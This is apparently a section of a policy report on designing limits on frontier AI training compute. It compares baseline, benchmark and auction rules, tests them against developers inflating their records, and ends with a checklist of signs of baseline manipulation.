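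| Event | Own-run baseline | Shared frontier | Benchmark | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Frontier 150, total 300 | Frontier 150, total 600 | Frontier 120, total 300 | Frontier 150, total 300 |
| A enlarges its last run before the law by 40% | A gains 60. Frontier 210, total 360 | Each developer gains 60. Frontier 210, total 840 | No change | No change |
| D enlarges its last run by 40% | D gains 6. Frontier 150, total 306 | No change | No change | No change |
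| A divides into two affiliates | No change if only one keeps A's record. Total 450 if both do | A gains a second 150. Total 750 | No change | No change |
| C and D merge | They lose 15. Total 285 | They lose 150. Total 450 | They can pool 60 units in one run. Frontier and total unchanged | They can pool 50 units in one run. Frontier and total unchanged |
| E enters | E gets nothing | E gains 150. Total 750 | E gets nothing until it has customers | E gains 20, and B and D lose 10 each. Frontier and total unchanged |
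| A trains nothing for a year | B leads with 90. Total 150 | B, C and D may reach 150. Total 450 | B leads with 120. Total 180 | B leads with 100. Total 160 |

The benchmark and the auction look almost immune to inflated training records, but only because the total is fixed. If the regulator calculated the total from past use, A's larger run would still raise it. Under a benchmark, A would also try to inflate its customer use, which this test doesn't cover. A reviewer should add a seventh event for any other quantity in the formula that a developer can influence.

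If A splits into two affiliates, the cap's effect can depend heavily on the rule's clause about company structure. Under a shared frontier, each affiliate may use 150 units for training, and if one hands its finished model to the other for further training, the effective frontier is 300 units. Under own-run baselines, the split has no effect unless both affiliates inherit A's whole record.

The merger result is odder because an own-run baseline counts only the merged company's largest run, which removes D's 15 units from the industry's total. That might suit a government that wants less training, but C would pay for D's staff and chips without getting any of D's allowance.

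Under the benchmark, E needs customers to get compute, but it usually needs compute to build a model before it can get customers. It could start by serving someone else's open model. If it won a customer base 5% the size of the existing industry's, it would get about 14 units, and A would get 114 instead of 120.

The best test for drafting errors is a year in which the leader, A, trains nothing. If an updating rule multiplies "the largest run this year" by 1.5, a developer that trains nothing has a cap of zero the next year and every year after. If the wording is changed to "the largest run so far", A's cap in the second year is 150 units, compared with 225 under a fixed baseline.

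The same test also shows an advantage of own-run baselines. If A stops for a year, the largest run anyone may do is B's 90 units, which is smaller than A's largest run so far. Under a shared frontier, B can go straight to 150 units, so A gives up its lead and the frontier advances anyway.

A reviewer should also test cut-off dates a few months earlier and later to see which developers' limits change. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's delayed pretraining run has moved from November to January, so a cut-off at the end of 2026 would exclude it.

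### The lower of two limits, with a floor

One way to combine the rules is to give each developer the lower of its own-run limit and a frontier ceiling, and let small developers use a minimum amount regardless:

permitted compute = the larger of the floor and min(own-run limit, frontier ceiling)

Suppose the floor is 30 units and the ceiling 150 in the first year, and both rise by 50% a year. A may use 150 units, B 90, C 45, and D and E 30 each. The total is 345, compared with 300 under plain own-run baselines. By the fifth year, D and E may each use 152.

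The ceiling and floor remove the motive for the largest and smallest developers to inflate their runs. If A enlarges its last run to 140 units, its own-run limit becomes 210, but the ceiling still holds it to 150. If D enlarges its run to 14, its own-run limit is 21, which is below the floor, so the floor still sets its limit. B and C can still gain by inflating. A 40% larger run raises B's limit from 90 to 126 and C's from 45 to 63.

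The ceiling has to follow a schedule fixed in advance. Otherwise A's 140-unit run would raise the ceiling too, and the second limit would be useless. The formula must also use the lower of the two limits. Alberta let plants use the less strict limit, which loosened the system.

The rule's main remaining weakness is that it entrenches A's lead. A's advantage over D falls from 10:1 to 5:1 and stays there, while B and C are no closer to A than before. If the ceiling rose by only 30% a year, B would catch up in the fifth year, but D would take more than a decade. The floor also gives developers a reason to split, because each new affiliate that the regulator fails to link to its parent brings another 30 units.

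The regulator needs audited records only for developers whose largest run exceeded 20 units, since all others get the floor. It also needs ownership records and one well-checked figure for the ceiling. It should define the floor in compute, because a company with few staff and little revenue can still rent enough chips for a very large run. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise cautions against customary measures of a developer's size that ignore how the AI industry works.

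### Moving from own records to the frontier

Another approach is to start with each developer's own record and shift weight to the frontier, as Australia is doing with its industrial facilities:

permitted compute in year t = (own weight × own baseline + frontier weight × frontier baseline) × 1.5ᵗ

With equal weights in the first year, D's allowance would be (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100) × 1.5 = 82.5 units. That is more than eight times its largest run, so a regulator that wants to avoid sudden jumps would start with a lower weight on the frontier. The table shows a transition that starts with that weight at zero.

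| Year | Own / frontier weight | A | D | E | Total, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 0 | 150 | 15 | 0 | 300 |
| 2 | 75 / 25 | 225 | 73 | 56 | 619 |
| 3 | 50 / 50 | 338 | 186 | 169 | 1,181 |
| 4 | 25 / 75 | 506 | 392 | 380 | 2,152 |
| 5 | 0 / 100 | 759 | 759 | 759 | 3,797 |

This prevents permanent entrenchment, lets E enter from the second year, and makes a small developer's record less valuable each year. If D had inflated its last run by 40%, its first-year allowance would rise by six units, from 15 to 21, whereas under equal weights in the first year it would have risen by only three, from 82.5 to 85.5.

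A's motive to enlarge its run lasts longer. If the frontier baseline comes from A's own record, a 40% larger run raises A's limit by 40% in every year of the transition. If the regulator fixes the frontier baseline at 100 beforehand, the gain shrinks to 20% when the two baselines are weighted equally and disappears in the fifth year.

The combination keeps the risks of convergence, because it ends as a shared frontier. Less obviously, it also lets total permitted compute grow faster than the stated limit. In a scheme with a 50% growth limit, the total grows by an average of 89% a year between the first year and the fifth, as the followers' limits catch up with A's. A government that had promised the public 50% would have to explain the difference.

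D's path is also uneven. Its limit rises almost fivefold between the first and second years, then by smaller and smaller factors. Multiplying the baselines instead of adding them fixes this:

baseline = own baseline^(own weight) × frontier baseline^(frontier weight)

D's limit would then grow by the same factor of about 2.7 each year, from 15 units to 40, 107, 285 and 759. But E's own record is zero, and multiplying by it would keep E's limit at zero until that record had no weight. A regulator that chose this version would have to add a floor or a starting allowance.

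Of the three combinations, this one needs the most data. The regulator must have a good record for every developer, including small ones, an audited figure for the frontier, and rules for dividing records when companies split. All of this matters most in the early years, when records are worst. The schedule of weights also has to stay in place when governments change, because A would benefit from each year of delay.

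### An auctioned total with a ceiling on each run

In the remaining combination, the regulator sells a fixed total and limits the size of each run. In the sample industry, it would sell 300 units in the first year with a ceiling of 150 per run, and 1,519 in the fifth with a ceiling of 759. At most two developers could reach the ceiling in any year, unless the regulator changed the ratio of the total to the ceiling.

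The ceiling stops A from putting every unit it can buy into a single model, which was the plain auction's worst weakness. The auction removes the shared frontier's main weakness, because the total no longer grows when another developer enters or A creates an affiliate. If the regulator publishes the ceiling and the total in advance, neither depends on any developer's record.

The auction still gives richer developers an advantage. D gets nothing once E joins the bidding, and A can still buy units to keep them from rivals unless the rule also limits purchases. If A, the leader, drops out for a year, the other three bid for only 160 of the 300 units. The regulator must then cancel the remaining 140 or sell them later, and selling them later would undo much of the slowdown from A's restraint.

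Developers may also try to move abroad. Bornstein and Bedi suspect they would if they had to pay for allowances, which is why their scheme gives allowances away. The two don't estimate how many developers would go. Moving a data centre is slow, but a company can rent chips in another country fairly quickly, so the law would have to cover training abroad by any developer that sells its models at home.

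*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an international agreement, includes a similar auction. As quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), it proposes capping the total production of compute and robots and selling tradable permits to the highest bidders. Those permits cover building chips, so a compute regulator would still need a separate ceiling on how much compute one developer may use for training. The plan would pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend, which avoids refunds that reward developers for past use or for buying more.

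The auction needs the least historical data, since one starting figure is enough to set the total and the ceiling. But it needs very good current data on who holds which allowances, who owns each bidder, and the full training history of every large model. The California report notes that companies that run or monitor data centres may be able to check training compute, which would give the regulator a source besides the developer.

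None of the three combinations does much to limit progress from better methods. Barnett found that even doubling a compute cap would have relatively little effect on how many past improvements researchers could have discovered under it. All three also fail if a developer can train on unmonitored chips, which is why Lifland considers verified disclosures necessary for nearly any limit on the inputs to AI research.

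The AI Futures Project recommends that government and companies pilot pacing rules, or at least the means of verifying compliance, before they are needed. A pilot would reveal problems that testing the rule in a spreadsheet would miss, such as jobs that two auditors classify differently. But the regulator should promise not to use the pilot's records as baselines, or developers will treat the pilot year as their last chance to inflate their baselines.

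### Signs of a manipulated baseline

A company can manipulate its baseline without falsifying any figures, as the case of a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, shows. The operator of New England's power grid paid large customers to use less electricity than their baseline, which it based on their recent use. Enforcement staff at the US energy regulator concluded that the mill had deliberately turned down its own generator while the operator was measuring the baseline, and bought power from the grid instead, at a cost of $120,000 (FERC, 2020). The mill then returned to normal operation and collected about $2.8 million in just over six months for reductions it never made.

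The operator normally recalculated the baseline every day, except when it accepted a customer's offer to cut use. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) explains that the mill therefore made an offer every day at the lowest price available, which kept its inflated baseline in place. FERC reached the same conclusion about a second mill.

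An AI developer would be harder to catch than the mill, because an oversized training run also produces a better model, whereas the mill had no good reason to leave its generator turned down. Investigators would need internal plans and budgets as well as compute logs. Larsen and Dean want companies to state in their disclosures that they aren't using the most likely loopholes, partly because a chief executive and board will want to check that such a statement is true before they make it. A regulator could similarly ask developers to state that nobody enlarged a run to raise the baseline.

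An easier way for a developer to inflate its baseline is to exploit how compute is measured. To save memory during training, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating everything raises the arithmetic from about six FLOP per parameter per token to about eight, without changing the model. Casper and colleagues want to count this repeated work because leaving it out lets developers hide compute. But if it counts, a developer could recalculate everything in the baseline year and stop afterwards. Its baseline would be a third larger, equal to more than eight months of growth at 50% a year.

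No item on this list proves manipulation, but each is a good reason to ask for documents.

- The last run before the cut-off is much larger than the developer's earlier budgets or chip bookings, and the next one returns to the old plan.
- The developer rents extra compute in the baseline period while its own chips sit idle.
- It moves chips from experiments to the final run shortly before the cut-off and moves them back soon after.
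- It abandons a very large run, or never uses the model.
- Its reported FLOP is well above six times parameters times training tokens in the baseline year, but not later.
- Developers cluster just on the favourable side of a threshold, as Branger and colleagues found with cement plants.
- After the cap starts, final runs shrink but the models keep improving quickly. The work may have moved to a teacher model. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.
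- Bills from cloud providers show more compute than the developer's logs, or one project's jobs turn up under several companies' names.
- The developer makes repeated small filings that happen to postpone a recalculation of its baseline.
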